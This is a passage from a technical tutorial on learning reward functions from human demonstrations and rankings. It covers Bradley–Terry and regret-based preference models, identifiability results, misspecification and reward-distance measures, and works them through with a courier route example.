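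A cruder approach splits a ranking of $K$ items into its $K(K-1)/2$ pairs and treats each pair as a separate answer. For A, B, C that gives 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.471, slightly less than 0.486, because some of the probability goes to cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which a ranking rules out. OpenAI used the split version to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that both versions converge on the true weights when the reward is linear, and that the full-ranking version has lower variance in large samples.

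### The loss, and the step from utilities to rewards

Fitting means choosing the utilities that make the judge's answers most probable, which is the same as minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum\big[\,y\log P(\tau_1\succ\tau_2)+(1-y)\log P(\tau_2\succ\tau_1)\big],$$

where $y$ is 1 if the judge picked $\tau_1$, 0 if the judge picked $\tau_2$, and 0.5 if the judge called them equal. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0, an answer that A beats C adds 0.127 to the loss, and the opposite answer adds 2.127. A model that gives every answer a 50% chance has a loss of 0.693 per answer.

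So far each ride has its own utility, so we cannot estimate the utility of a ride that nobody has compared. The usual solution is to assume that a ride's utility is the sum of the rewards for its states, $U(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}r(s)$, and to fit the rewards directly. Christiano and colleagues introduced a version that uses a neural network for the rewards. Judges gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the network supplied rewards for the rest.

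With a linear reward, each answer pushes the weights by $(y-P)\,(\phi(\tau_1)-\phi(\tau_2))$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that $\tau_1$ wins. Only differences in features matter:

| Comparison | Steep | Riverside | Quiet | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| B against C | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A against C | 0 | +1 | −1 | 2 |

Routes B and C each have one quiet stretch, so comparing them isolates the steep weight, which must be −1. The other two rows show only that the riverside weight exceeds the quiet weight by 2. Weights of 3 and 1 fit, as do 1 and −1, so the ambiguity left by MaxEnt IRL remains. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that comparisons constrain the relative order of clips but do not uniquely identify the reward of each step.

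Comparisons exclude the all-zero reward, which cannot explain why a judge consistently prefers one ride to another. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) make this argument in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* for their method T-REX, which fits a network to ranked demonstrations.

### Where the planning went

The loss for a pair of trajectories depends only on the states in those two trajectories. The denominator has two terms, whereas the partition function in MaxEnt IRL has one for every possible ride. The loss therefore needs neither MaxEnt IRL's backward and forward passes nor transition probabilities. Brown and colleagues describe the problem as binary classification that requires no access to an MDP. For two clips of 50 steps, a program evaluates the network 100 times, sums the outputs for each clip and applies one logistic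 function. The amount of computation would be the same on Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments as on the courier's six.

A machine still has to solve a decision problem to use the fitted reward. Even if it knows the true rewards, a machine that always takes the most rewarding next stretch will turn into a quiet street and get a return of 1 or 0. To find route A, it has to consider the stretches beyond the hill, either by planning on a map or by trial and error. Brown and colleagues therefore ran a standard reinforcement learning algorithm on the fitted reward. Ranking still saves a lot of computation, because it requires solving the decision problem only once, after the fit, whereas MaxEnt IRL solves it at every gradient step.

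Optimising the reward also favours options whose scores are too high by mistake. An option that appears in few comparisons, for example, can get a high score by luck. Zhu and colleagues showed that, for any number of comparisons, there are cases where picking the highest-scoring option loses at least 0.1 of expected reward, even when no decision affects later ones. Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of options that the data cover poorly.

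### Rankings without noise fix only the order

Suppose the judge always prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 then give an average loss of 0.251 per answer. Multiplying them by 5 cuts the loss to 0.0045, and multiplying them by 10 instead cuts it to 0.00003. The loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, so no finite utilities minimise it, as with a courier who takes A every morning. The size of the fitted utilities therefore depends on the penalty.

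With one answer for each of the three pairs and a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum U^2$, the fitted gap between neighbouring routes is 1.76 when $\lambda=0.1$ and 3.39 when $\lambda=0.01$. The fit would be exactly the same for a judge whose true utilities were 20, 1 and 0. Zhu and colleagues instead require the weights to sum to zero and cap their overall size. If the judge always ranks a given pair the same way, the overall size of the fitted weights reaches the cap.

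When outcomes depend on chance, ranking them is not enough to identify the best action. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that can take a safe reward of 0 or a gamble with equal odds of winning some amount or losing 10. A judge who always prefers the higher total ranks winning first, the safe reward second and losing third, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. But the gamble has a higher expected reward than the safe option only if the win is worth more than 10. Economists face the same problem when they infer utilities from choices made under a budget. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) notes that any increasing transformation of a utility explains such choices equally well, and so estimates a set of utilities instead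 of a single one.

A judge's inconsistency indicates the size of the gap between two utilities. If A beats B in 73 of 100 answers, the estimated gap is about 1, with a standard error of 0.23. This estimate is valid only if the judge's errors have the cause that the model assumes. A judge who greatly prefers A to C but presses the wrong button 12% of the time will choose A 88% of the time, the same rate as a careful judge with a gap of 2.

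### Training on short clips

In some of their tests with simulated running robots, Brown and colleagues had nine ranked trajectories, which make only 36 pairs, too few to train a network with thousands of parameters. Each trajectory was 1,000 steps long, so they cut out random clips of 50 steps, gave each clip the rank of its trajectory, and trained on 5,000 pairs of clips. They trained five networks on different random pairs and divided each network's output by its standard deviation before averaging, because the rankings don't determine the scale of the output. Agents trained on the resulting rewards often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration.

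Inherited labels are often wrong about the clips themselves. Cutting the courier's three rides into single stretches and pairing them across routes gives 12 pairs. The inherited label is right for six, wrong for four, and the other two are ties between identical kinds of road. The errors do not cancel out. In two of the three pairs that compare a hill with a quiet street, the label ranks the hill higher, because the best route includes a hill. A reward fitted to these labels would rate hills above quiet streets, although the true rewards are −1 for hills and +1 for quiet streets. Longer clips reduce the problem. With clips of two stretches, every label is correct, but there are again only three pairs.

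Systematic errors, where something bad regularly appears in the better trajectories, are more dangerous than random noise in the labels, which would average out over more clips. Varied demonstrations help reduce these systematic errors. For example, a few rides that went over the hill without reaching the river would show that the hill was not what made route A good.

Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare each pair of clips directly, which avoided inherited labels. Direct comparisons can also determine weights that comparisons of whole routes leave undetermined. A judge who adds up rewards would prefer a clip of the riverside path to one of the main road with probability 0.953, a log-odds of 3. The main road has none of the three features, so the riverside weight must be 3 and the quiet weight 1.

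### Binary labels, graded labels and ratings

Unlike a binary label, a graded label records how much better the winning clip was, for instance "slightly better" or "much better". An analyst can enter these grades into the same loss as values of $y$ between 0.5 and 1. If "slightly better" counts as 0.6 and "much better" as 0.9, the best-fitting gaps are 0.41 and 2.20. These gaps are finite even for a judge who always prefers the same clip, but their size depends on the analyst's choice of 0.6 and 0.9. Letting judges call two clips equal is a mild form of grading, and that answer pulls the two clips' utilities together. Knox and colleagues also offered "can't tell" and left those answers out, because not knowing which clip is better is different from being indifferent between them.

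With ratings, the judge marks each trajectory separately, and the analyst fits the summed rewards to the marks by ordinary regression. Ratings contain the most information if the judge uses the scale exactly as the analyst assumes. Marks of 2, 1 and 0 for the three routes would recover all three of the courier's weights, which comparisons of the same routes cannot do. But a judge who marks out of ten might give 9, 6 and 3, and the regression would then return −3 for steep, 12 for riverside and 6 for quiet. These are three times the courier's weights, with a further 3 added to riverside and quiet. Comparisons avoid the errors that arise when judges use the scale differently or when one judge's standards drift during an afternoon.

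Brown and colleagues also allow ratings to be used just to rank trajectories. They point out that even when scores are available, the algorithm still has to infer why some trajectories are better than others.

### Do people add up rewards?

All the methods above assume that people judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues argued in 2022 that people instead judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available, which they call regret. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return from state $s$ under the best policy, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the return from taking action $a$ there and acting optimally afterwards. For a clip $\sigma$,

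$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2)-\text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big).$$

The two models predict opposite preferences between the first stretches of A and B, the hill and the quiet street. The partial returns are −1 and +1, so a judge who adds up rewards prefers the quiet street with probability 0.881. The best return from the depot is 2. It is still possible after turning towards the hill, so that turn has a regret of 0, while turning towards the quiet street leaves at most 1, for a regret of 1. A judge who goes by regret prefers the hill with probability 0.731. The models agree on complete rides, because the regrets of 0, 1 and 2 are as far apart as the returns. They disagree again when outcomes depend on chance, as with a winning lottery ticket, which has a high return even though buying it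 was a bad decision.

To test the models, Knox and colleagues recruited people online to judge clips of a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. The van earned 50 for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and paid 1 or 2 for each move, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Participants learned these values as sums of money, so the researchers knew the true reward and could calculate the regret of every clip. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

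| Model | Loss on held-out answers |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 |
| Partial return | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model typically assigned a probability of 57% to the participants' actual answers, compared with 54% for the partial return model and 50% for guessing. Regret is clearly the better model, but neither predicts individual answers well. More direct evidence for regret comes from pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, where participants still tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

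The researchers then fitted rewards to the answers. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the partial-return model did, and with about 180 or more, both always did. They had collected part of the data specifically to help the partial-return model, which did worse than a van moving at random without that data.

Calculating regret requires $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for each candidate reward, so the algorithm needs a transition model and must repeatedly solve an MDP, both of which ranking had avoided. Knox and colleagues reduced the computation by working out in advance the expected feature totals of a fixed set of policies. For any new weights, the algorithm can then quickly find the best policy in the set and use its value as an approximation.

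*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why adding up rewards works so well in practice. If people judge by regret, the standard fit learns the negative of each step's regret, known as the optimal advantage, and treats it as a reward. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others have a negative advantage, so the same behaviour remains optimal. However, small errors in the learned values can give a loop of steps a positive total, and the agent may then repeat the loop for ever.

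The mistake also matters when the world changes. The courier's advantages are 0, −1 and −2 for the three turnings at the depot, and 0 everywhere else. Each turning's advantage is the log of the courier's probability of taking it, plus 0.41, so the advantages fail as rewards after the flood, just as the log-probabilities did.

### What the judge knows, and what the question asks

Calculating regret assumes that the judge knows the best behaviour. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, object that this confuses goals with beliefs. A judge who has never heard of the riverside path will prefer the quiet street to the hill. An algorithm that assumes the judge knows the map will infer that the judge cares little for the river. Marklund and Van Roy propose the bootstrapped return, $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$, where $s_T$ is the clip's last state and $V$ is the judge's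 estimate, right or wrong, of the reward to come. The algorithm fits $r$ and $V$ together, so that mistaken beliefs end up in $V$.

They tested this on a 5-by-5 grid with two simulated judges who shared a goal, one of whom wrongly believed that the grid wrapped around at the edges. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Comparing clips that end in the same state was faster, because $V$ then cancels out. The simulation shows that the method works when judges behave as it assumes, but it doesn't show whether people behave that way.

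Experiments suggest that people's beliefs about an agent also affect how they rank its behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed one group a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well and another a video of it crashing. Both groups then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. The group that saw the crash favoured the cautious drives more (p = 0.015, with 46 people in each group). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that saw no video. *SP3O* (2026) makes a related assumption in its model, that the judge needs to understand only how the policy under evaluation behaves, not what the best policy would do.

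People's answers also depend on the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers towards partial return, with nine people per group. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on the fit to regret. Teaching people to calculate either quantity worked better than rewording the question, at least when they then judged the task they had trained on. In a second task, regret matched the answers of untrained people more closely than partial return matched the answers of people trained to calculate it. This supports regret as the better description of untrained judgement, though the groups had only ten people each.

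The same dispute now arises with language models. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that standard methods score an unfinished piece of reasoning by the rewards it has received so far, while people judge it by how they expect it to continue.

One way to avoid the problem is to compare whole trajectories from the same starting point, because partial return and regret agree on these when transitions are deterministic. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) does this with simulated judges, citing evidence that summed rewards on clips do not match human answers. But a single label then covers every step of a long trajectory, which makes it harder to tell which steps led to it.

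## Mathematical results: what each kind of data can determine

A demonstration has the same mathematical form as a comparison of two complete rides. In both, a person picks one ride from a list, with probability proportional to the exponential of that ride's return. The judge chooses between two rides, while the demonstrator chooses among all rides that start at the depot.

### One family of likelihoods

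Zhu and colleagues use this common form to analyse both methods together when transitions are deterministic. In the Plackett–Luce model, a demonstration is a ranking that stops after the first choice, so it shows which trajectory was chosen from a very large set but not how the others rank.

When outcomes depend on chance, a demonstrator cannot choose a whole trajectory, only an action in each state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) describes a link between demonstrations and preferences that still holds in this case. In each state, a demonstrator who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model makes a Bradley–Terry choice, extended from two options to several, among the available actions. The utility of action $a$ is $Q(s,a)/\sigma$, where $Q$ is the soft value of the action and $\sigma$ is the temperature.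 A demonstration is then a series of these choices, one for each state visited.

These utilities are more constrained than those in an ordinary ranking model because each $Q$ value depends on the soft values of later states, which links the utilities in different states. The analyst also has to split each utility into the part earned now and the part earned later. This step is unnecessary when a judge evaluates a clip by adding up its rewards.

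### How fast the error shrinks

For $n$ comparisons of complete trajectories and a linear reward with $d$ features, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound of the following form, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ (a small penalty term is left out here):

$$\|\hat w-w^*\|_\Sigma\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}}.$$

$C$ is a constant, and $\kappa$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take given the limits on the features and weights, where $p$ is the probability that one ride beats another. If returns can differ by at most 2, $\kappa$ is 0.105. If they can differ by 10, $\kappa$ is 0.000045, because a judge comparing rides that far apart nearly always gives the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the difference.

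The left-hand side measures error only in directions that the comparisons tested. Its square is the squared error in the predicted difference between the two returns, averaged over all comparisons. Adding 2 to both the courier's riverside and quiet weights doesn't change the difference in return between any two routes, so it doesn't count as error, and the bound can be tiny even when both weights are wrong by 2.

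The bound for MaxEnt IRL, which Zhu and colleagues describe as the first of its kind, has an extra factor of $|\mathcal T|^2$ in the numerator inside the square root, where $|\mathcal T|$ is the number of trajectories the demonstrator could have taken. This factor is 9 for the courier and about $10^{19}$ for the town with 3.5 billion routes, where it makes the guarantee useless. But this is an upper bound, so the method may do better than it guarantees. Ziebart and colleagues' taxi model predicted routes well in a city with far more possible routes than recorded trips. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that splitting each demonstration into pairwise comparisons could improve the bound.

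The usual large-sample formulas give a more realistic picture for the courier. These are the standard errors of the two gaps in return, both of which are truly 1:

| Data | Gap between A and B | Gap between B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| 100 comparisons, spread evenly over the three pairs | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 100 comparisons of B with C | no estimate | 0.23 |

Demonstrations give more precise estimates for good routes because the courier rides them often. Only about 34 of the 100 rides provide information about the gap between B and C, but a researcher who cares about that gap can ask a judge to compare the two directly. Neither kind of data requires less human input in general.

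Belomestny and colleagues study demonstrations in continuous state spaces without assuming that the reward is linear. If the state has $k$ dimensions and $b$ measures how smoothly the $Q$ values vary, the squared error after $N$ steps shrinks roughly as $N^{-2b/(2b+k)}$. They also prove that no estimator can beat this rate. With $b=1$, halving the squared error takes four times as much data in two dimensions and 64 times as much in ten.

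The error in that result is the distance to one chosen reward, which may differ from the true one. Many rewards explain the same policy, so Belomestny and colleagues pick the one with the smallest average square over the states and actions the demonstrator visits. Suppose the courier's ride consists of three moves: onto the first stretch, onto the second, and up to the door. The same rule gives each move on route A a reward of 0.14, each move on B −0.19, and each move on C −0.53. This reward is unique and reproduces the courier's choices exactly, but it gives the hill on route A the same reward as the riverside path.

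### What unlimited data leave undetermined

More data would not separate the hill from the river in this example. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out for each kind of data which changes to the reward would leave even an infinite data set exactly the same. The most important of these changes is potential shaping. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, and add to the reward for each move

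$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state the agent leaves and $s'$ the one it enters. Along a trajectory the additions cancel, except for the terms from the first and last states.

For instance, let $\Phi$ be 3 on route A's hill and 0 everywhere else. Turning onto the hill now earns 2 instead of −1, and moving on to the riverside path earns 0 instead of 3. Route A still has a return of 2, so a courier with this shifted reward would take each route exactly as often as before. An observer who gives each stretch its own reward cannot tell a courier who likes the hill from one who puts up with it to reach the riverside path. The Roadworld simulations discussed later also include different weights that give the same behaviour.

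The table gives the main results for a known environment, discount factor and temperature. If the temperature is unknown, the scale of the reward is undetermined as well.

| Unlimited data | Changes that remain undetected |
|---|---|
| The policy of an optimal demonstrator who uses every best action | Any change that keeps the same best actions in every state |
| The policy of a Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator | Potential shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average |
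| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to the rewards of impossible moves |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and changes to moves the agent can never reach |
| Noiseless comparisons of clips of any length | At least rescaling and changes to impossible moves; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
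| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least rescaling and everything that noisy comparisons of complete trajectories miss |

"Noisy" here means that the judge's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Noisy comparisons determine more about the reward function than noiseless ones, because the sizes of the differences in reward can be calculated from the error rates.

An optimal demonstrator's trajectories reveal even less about the reward than the whole policy does, because they barely constrain the reward in states the demonstrator never visits. If the courier takes A every morning, B and C may have returns of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, or −50 and 1.9, as long as neither beats A. A single comparison between B and C gives direct evidence of their order. If their returns differ by 1, a judge's choice of B over C makes B 2.7 times as likely as C to be the better route, and ten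 such comparisons would usually settle the order. A courier who sometimes takes B and C also reveals their order, but only through departures from the best route.

Clip comparisons seem to determine the reward of every move except those that cannot happen. This result depends on two generous assumptions, one of which is that the judge can compare clips of different lengths, and even a single move with an empty clip. Few people could say consistently, for example, whether a stretch of road is better than nothing. If all clips have the same length, adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes none of the judge's answers.

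The other assumption is that judges add up rewards. Knox and colleagues' experiments instead supported a model in which judges compare by regret, which depends on the reward only through the optimal advantage. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's policy fully determines that advantage, so regret-based comparisons cannot determine more about the reward than the policy does. In the courier's case, a judge using regret would give the same answers under the true reward and the shifted one. Whether rankings determine more about the reward than demonstrations therefore depends partly on how people make comparisons.

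Skalse and colleagues show that the ambiguity most kinds of data leave in the reward function does not matter if an agent only needs an optimal policy for the same environment. Noiseless comparisons are the exception when outcomes depend on chance, because the order of the outcomes does not determine which gamble is best.

A change of environment is more dangerous. If rewards can depend on the state an action leads to, Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward may take any expected value for actions whose transition probabilities have changed. Shaping can cause a related problem, as the flood shows. The shifted reward adds 3 for turning onto the hill and subtracts 3 for leaving it. If the subtraction applies wherever the hill leads, route A still gets its correct return of −1 after the flood. But if the algorithm has recorded the subtraction as a low reward for the riverside path,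 A gets a return of 2, because the rider no longer takes that path. Comparisons of clips can prevent this by determining the reward for the riverside path separately, provided that the judge adds up rewards.

### Adding environments and discount factors

Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that fit a maximum-causal-entropy policy. Choose any number $v(s)$ for each state. The reward

$$f(s,a)=\sigma\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

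then reproduces the policy exactly, and $v$ is its soft value. Setting $v$ to zero gives the log-probability "reward" that Rawat and Rust warn about. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves one free number per state.

Observing the same agent's policy under a different discount factor or different transition probabilities gives a second equation for the same $f$. Together, the two equations determine the reward up to a constant if the two problems differ enough in how actions affect the future. Cao and colleagues call such a pair "value-distinguishing".

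Suppose the courier is less patient on some mornings, with a discount factor of 0.5, and the observer knows this. Routes A, B and C are then worth 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so the courier takes them on 30%, 39% and 30% of those mornings. A courier who loved the hill, with a reward of 2 for the hill on A and 0 for the river, would behave the same as the first when patient, but would take the routes on 48%, 29% and 23% of the less patient mornings.

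With weights shared across stretches, these mornings determine everything. The log-odds of the routes are

$$\text{A against B: }\ \gamma(w_{\text{steep}}-w_{\text{quiet}})+\gamma^2w_{\text{riverside}},\qquad \text{B against C: }\ -\gamma^2w_{\text{steep}}.$$

At $\gamma=1$ both are 1, and at $\gamma=0.5$ they are −0.25 and 0.25. The only weights that fit are −1 for steep, 3 for riverside and 1 for quiet, which removes the ambiguity of 2 that both methods left before. But if each of the six stretches has its own reward, no number of discount factors can determine the rewards. The observer can compare first stretches with each other and second stretches with each other, but every ride has exactly one of each, so adding a constant to all the rewards in either group changes none of these comparisons.

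The two situations' discount factors also need to differ substantially. If they were 1 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the log-odds of A against B on the less patient mornings would change the estimated riverside weight by about 1. If they were 1 and 0.5, the same error would change it by 0.04. Cao and colleagues note more generally that the equations must be well conditioned, because policies estimated from data always contain some error.

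One task can be enough to determine the reward if the task ends at a known time and the reward doesn't change over time. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer future steps to consider, which has a similar effect to changing the discount factor. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward in a deterministic task is determined up to a constant if the agent can wait in its starting state and can reach every other state within $d$ moves, the horizon is at least $d+1$, and the observer knows the reward for the final state.

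Rankings need extra environments less often than demonstrations do. A judge who adds up rewards can compare the riverside path with the main road on an ordinary morning. If the judge goes by regret, varying the environment is still useful, for the same reason as with demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues recommend varying the environment over mixing several kinds of data from one environment, because most kinds leave similar aspects of the reward undetermined there.

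### When the model of the person is wrong

The results above assume that people behave as the model specifies. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) notes that the standard models are wrong in most applications and examines exactly which errors each can tolerate. The sequel, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), concludes that a very wide class of models cannot guarantee accurate inference if the observed policy, the discount factor or the transition probabilities contain even an arbitrarily small error.

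Potential shaping helps explain how such a small error can do so much damage. Suppose an observer believes the courier's discount factor is 0.99 when it is really 1. One reward that fits the observer's model adds 990 for turning onto the hill on route A and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it. At a discount factor of 0.99, the two amounts cancel because the second comes one step later. At the true factor of 1, they add up to −10, so route A's return falls from 2 to −8 and the route drops from first place to last. Halving the error in the discount factor would not help, because a potential twice as large would also fit.

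An algorithm that penalizes large rewards would probably never return this reward function, but that protection comes from the penalty. The theorem concerns what the data alone can guarantee. Dividing continuous states into cells also changes the assumed transition probabilities, which introduces an error of the kind Skalse and Abate describe.

Comparisons of clips avoid this failure if judges add up undiscounted rewards. The fit uses neither a discount factor nor transition probabilities, and it rules out a large hidden potential. It does use a model of the judge's errors, which Skalse and colleagues say is essential to their results for noisy comparisons. If a judge sometimes pressed the wrong button no matter how large the difference in reward, the fit would still rank the clips correctly, but the sizes of the gaps between their rewards would be meaningless.

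An observer can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on this error. If roadworks close route A for a month and the observer doesn't know, an observer using MaxEnt IRL will conclude that the courier now dislikes A. With comparisons, the researcher supplies the options and so knows what they were.

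Trying to learn a person's errors and preferences together raises a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour alone cannot separate what an agent wants from how it plans. The courier's choices fit somebody who tends to pick routes with high returns, where the returns are 2, 1 and 0. They fit equally well somebody who tends to pick routes with low returns, where the returns are −2, −1 and 0. They also fit somebody who wants nothing and follows a habit. Observing more environments does not help, because a person who reliably does the opposite of what they want will do so everywhere. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because these alternatives are about as simple as the sensible one.

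The observer has to assume something about how behaviour relates to preferences. Rankings also require such an assumption, because a judge who always picks the worse ride gives the same answers as a judge with the opposite tastes who always picks the better one. The assumption is easier to defend for rankings, because the researcher has asked the judge to pick the better ride.

### Demonstrators who are still learning

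A new courier's mistakes are a milder form of irrationality because they fade with experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from a person who is still learning what to do. Their answer depends on how the person learns and on what counts as success.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the learner's total shortfall, compared with always acting optimally, grows more slowly than the number of days. Suppose the courier takes C for two days and B for three, then settles on A. The shortfall is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. An observer who names yesterday's route as today's best has the same shortfall, plus any shortfall from the first day's blind guess. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, they prove that the observer's shortfall exceeds the learner's by at most one unit, or one unit per state when there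 are several states. The observer's average shortfall per day therefore approaches zero.

No algorithm can recover the reward itself under the same assumption. For any algorithm, there is a learner for whom the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of days. As with the courier who always takes A, once the learner has settled on an option, its actions look the same whatever the other options are worth.

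The observer can recover more if the learner chooses in a Boltzmann-rational way and its estimates converge on the truth. The observer takes the log of each action's overall frequency and shifts the results so that they add up to a known total. As the record grows, early mistakes make up a smaller share of it, and the average error goes to zero. With several states, this method recovers $Q$ values, which the observer must still separate into present and future reward. For this kind of learner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, guarantees about finding the best action or matching the learner's eventual policy.

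Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems do not cover rankings. People can judge routes without a demonstrator's skill at finding them, but rankings don't help when people are still discovering their own tastes. The researchers give the example of somebody who tries many film genres before finding out that they like thrillers. That person's early comparisons would be as unreliable as their early choices.

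### Measuring the distance between two rewards

To find out which method recovers a reward better, a researcher needs a measure that ignores differences the data cannot determine. Subtracting one reward's values from the other's doesn't ignore them, and neither does correlation. The true reward and the shifted one lead to the same behaviour, but their correlation across the six stretches is −0.06.

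Rank correlation compares the order in which two rewards place a set of trajectories. It doesn't depend on scale, or on shaping if the trajectories share a start and an end. The weights that MaxEnt IRL found for the courier, −1, 1 and −1, have a rank correlation of 1 on the three routes. The weights of 2, 1 and 0 that favour hills have 0.5, because they put C above B. Rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the gaps between trajectories, which matters when the agent chooses between gambles. It also depends on which trajectories the researcher includes. On the flooded map, the same MaxEnt weights have a rank correlation of 0.

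Policy regret is the true return lost by following the best policy under the learned reward instead of the best possible policy. It is different from the regret by which people may judge clips. The weights that favour hills have a policy regret of 0 before the flood, since they lead to A. After the flood they lead to A or C, with a regret of 2 or 1 respectively. Policy regret is the most relevant measure for a machine that will act on the reward in a known environment, but it covers only that environment and requires solving a decision problem for each reward.

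Canonical distances compare the rewards directly after putting both into a standard form. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, review the main ones. The first, called EPIC, dates from 2021. It replaces each reward with

$$R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big],$$

where capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The added averages cancel any potential shaping. EPIC then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms and reports $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which also removes scale and any constant. Identical preferences give 0 and opposite ones give 1. With complete data, the courier's true and shifted rewards are at distance 0.

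The data are rarely complete, because the averages run over moves between every pair of states. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 such moves, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. A later method, DARD, uses the transition probabilities to concentrate on moves that are closer to being possible. STARC, another family of distances, gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case policy regret, which makes its distances easier to interpret. The versions of STARC that track regret most closely need value functions, which take much more computation.

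Nyanhongo and colleagues' method, SRRD, is designed for data in which most moves are missing. It averages over the states that actually follow each move in the sample, then adds terms to cancel the remaining shaping. The researchers compare upper limits on the error that shaping can cause in each method, relative to the size of the rewards. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that the sample contains nearly all the moves that follow the environment's dynamics, so it covers only part of the problem of missing data.

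Their experiments support the ranking. On a grid of 400 squares, they sampled a reward and a shaped copy of it, between which the correct distance is 0. When the samples covered few moves, SRRD came closest to 0. EPIC did barely better than a correlation with no correction when the agent could only step to neighbouring squares.

They also tested whether the distances could identify which of several agents a reward came from, by matching it to the nearest labelled examples. This table gives the accuracy for rewards that MaxEnt IRL had inferred:

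| Setting | No correction | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 57.4% | 57.5% | 68.9% | 70.0% |
| Bouncing balls | 39.7% | 46.0% | 50.8% | 49.9% |
| Drone combat | 70.3% | 77.7% | 73.2% | 76.7% |
| Hospital records | 57.8% | 59.1% | 53.9% | 60.2% |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of setting and reward type, and than DARD in 24. Its advantage was largest on handwritten rewards to which the researchers had deliberately added shaping. Inferred rewards probably also differ in ways that none of these corrections removes.

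A canonical distance also discards information that clip comparisons may have recovered. If a ranking method correctly attributes the courier's preference to the river and MaxEnt IRL attributes it to the hill, both can score 0. Those scores are fair if the machine will ride the same roads. If the learned rewards are assigned to stretches of road and the river may flood, the researcher should also measure policy regret on the flooded map.

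## Numerical evidence: dividing continuous states into cells

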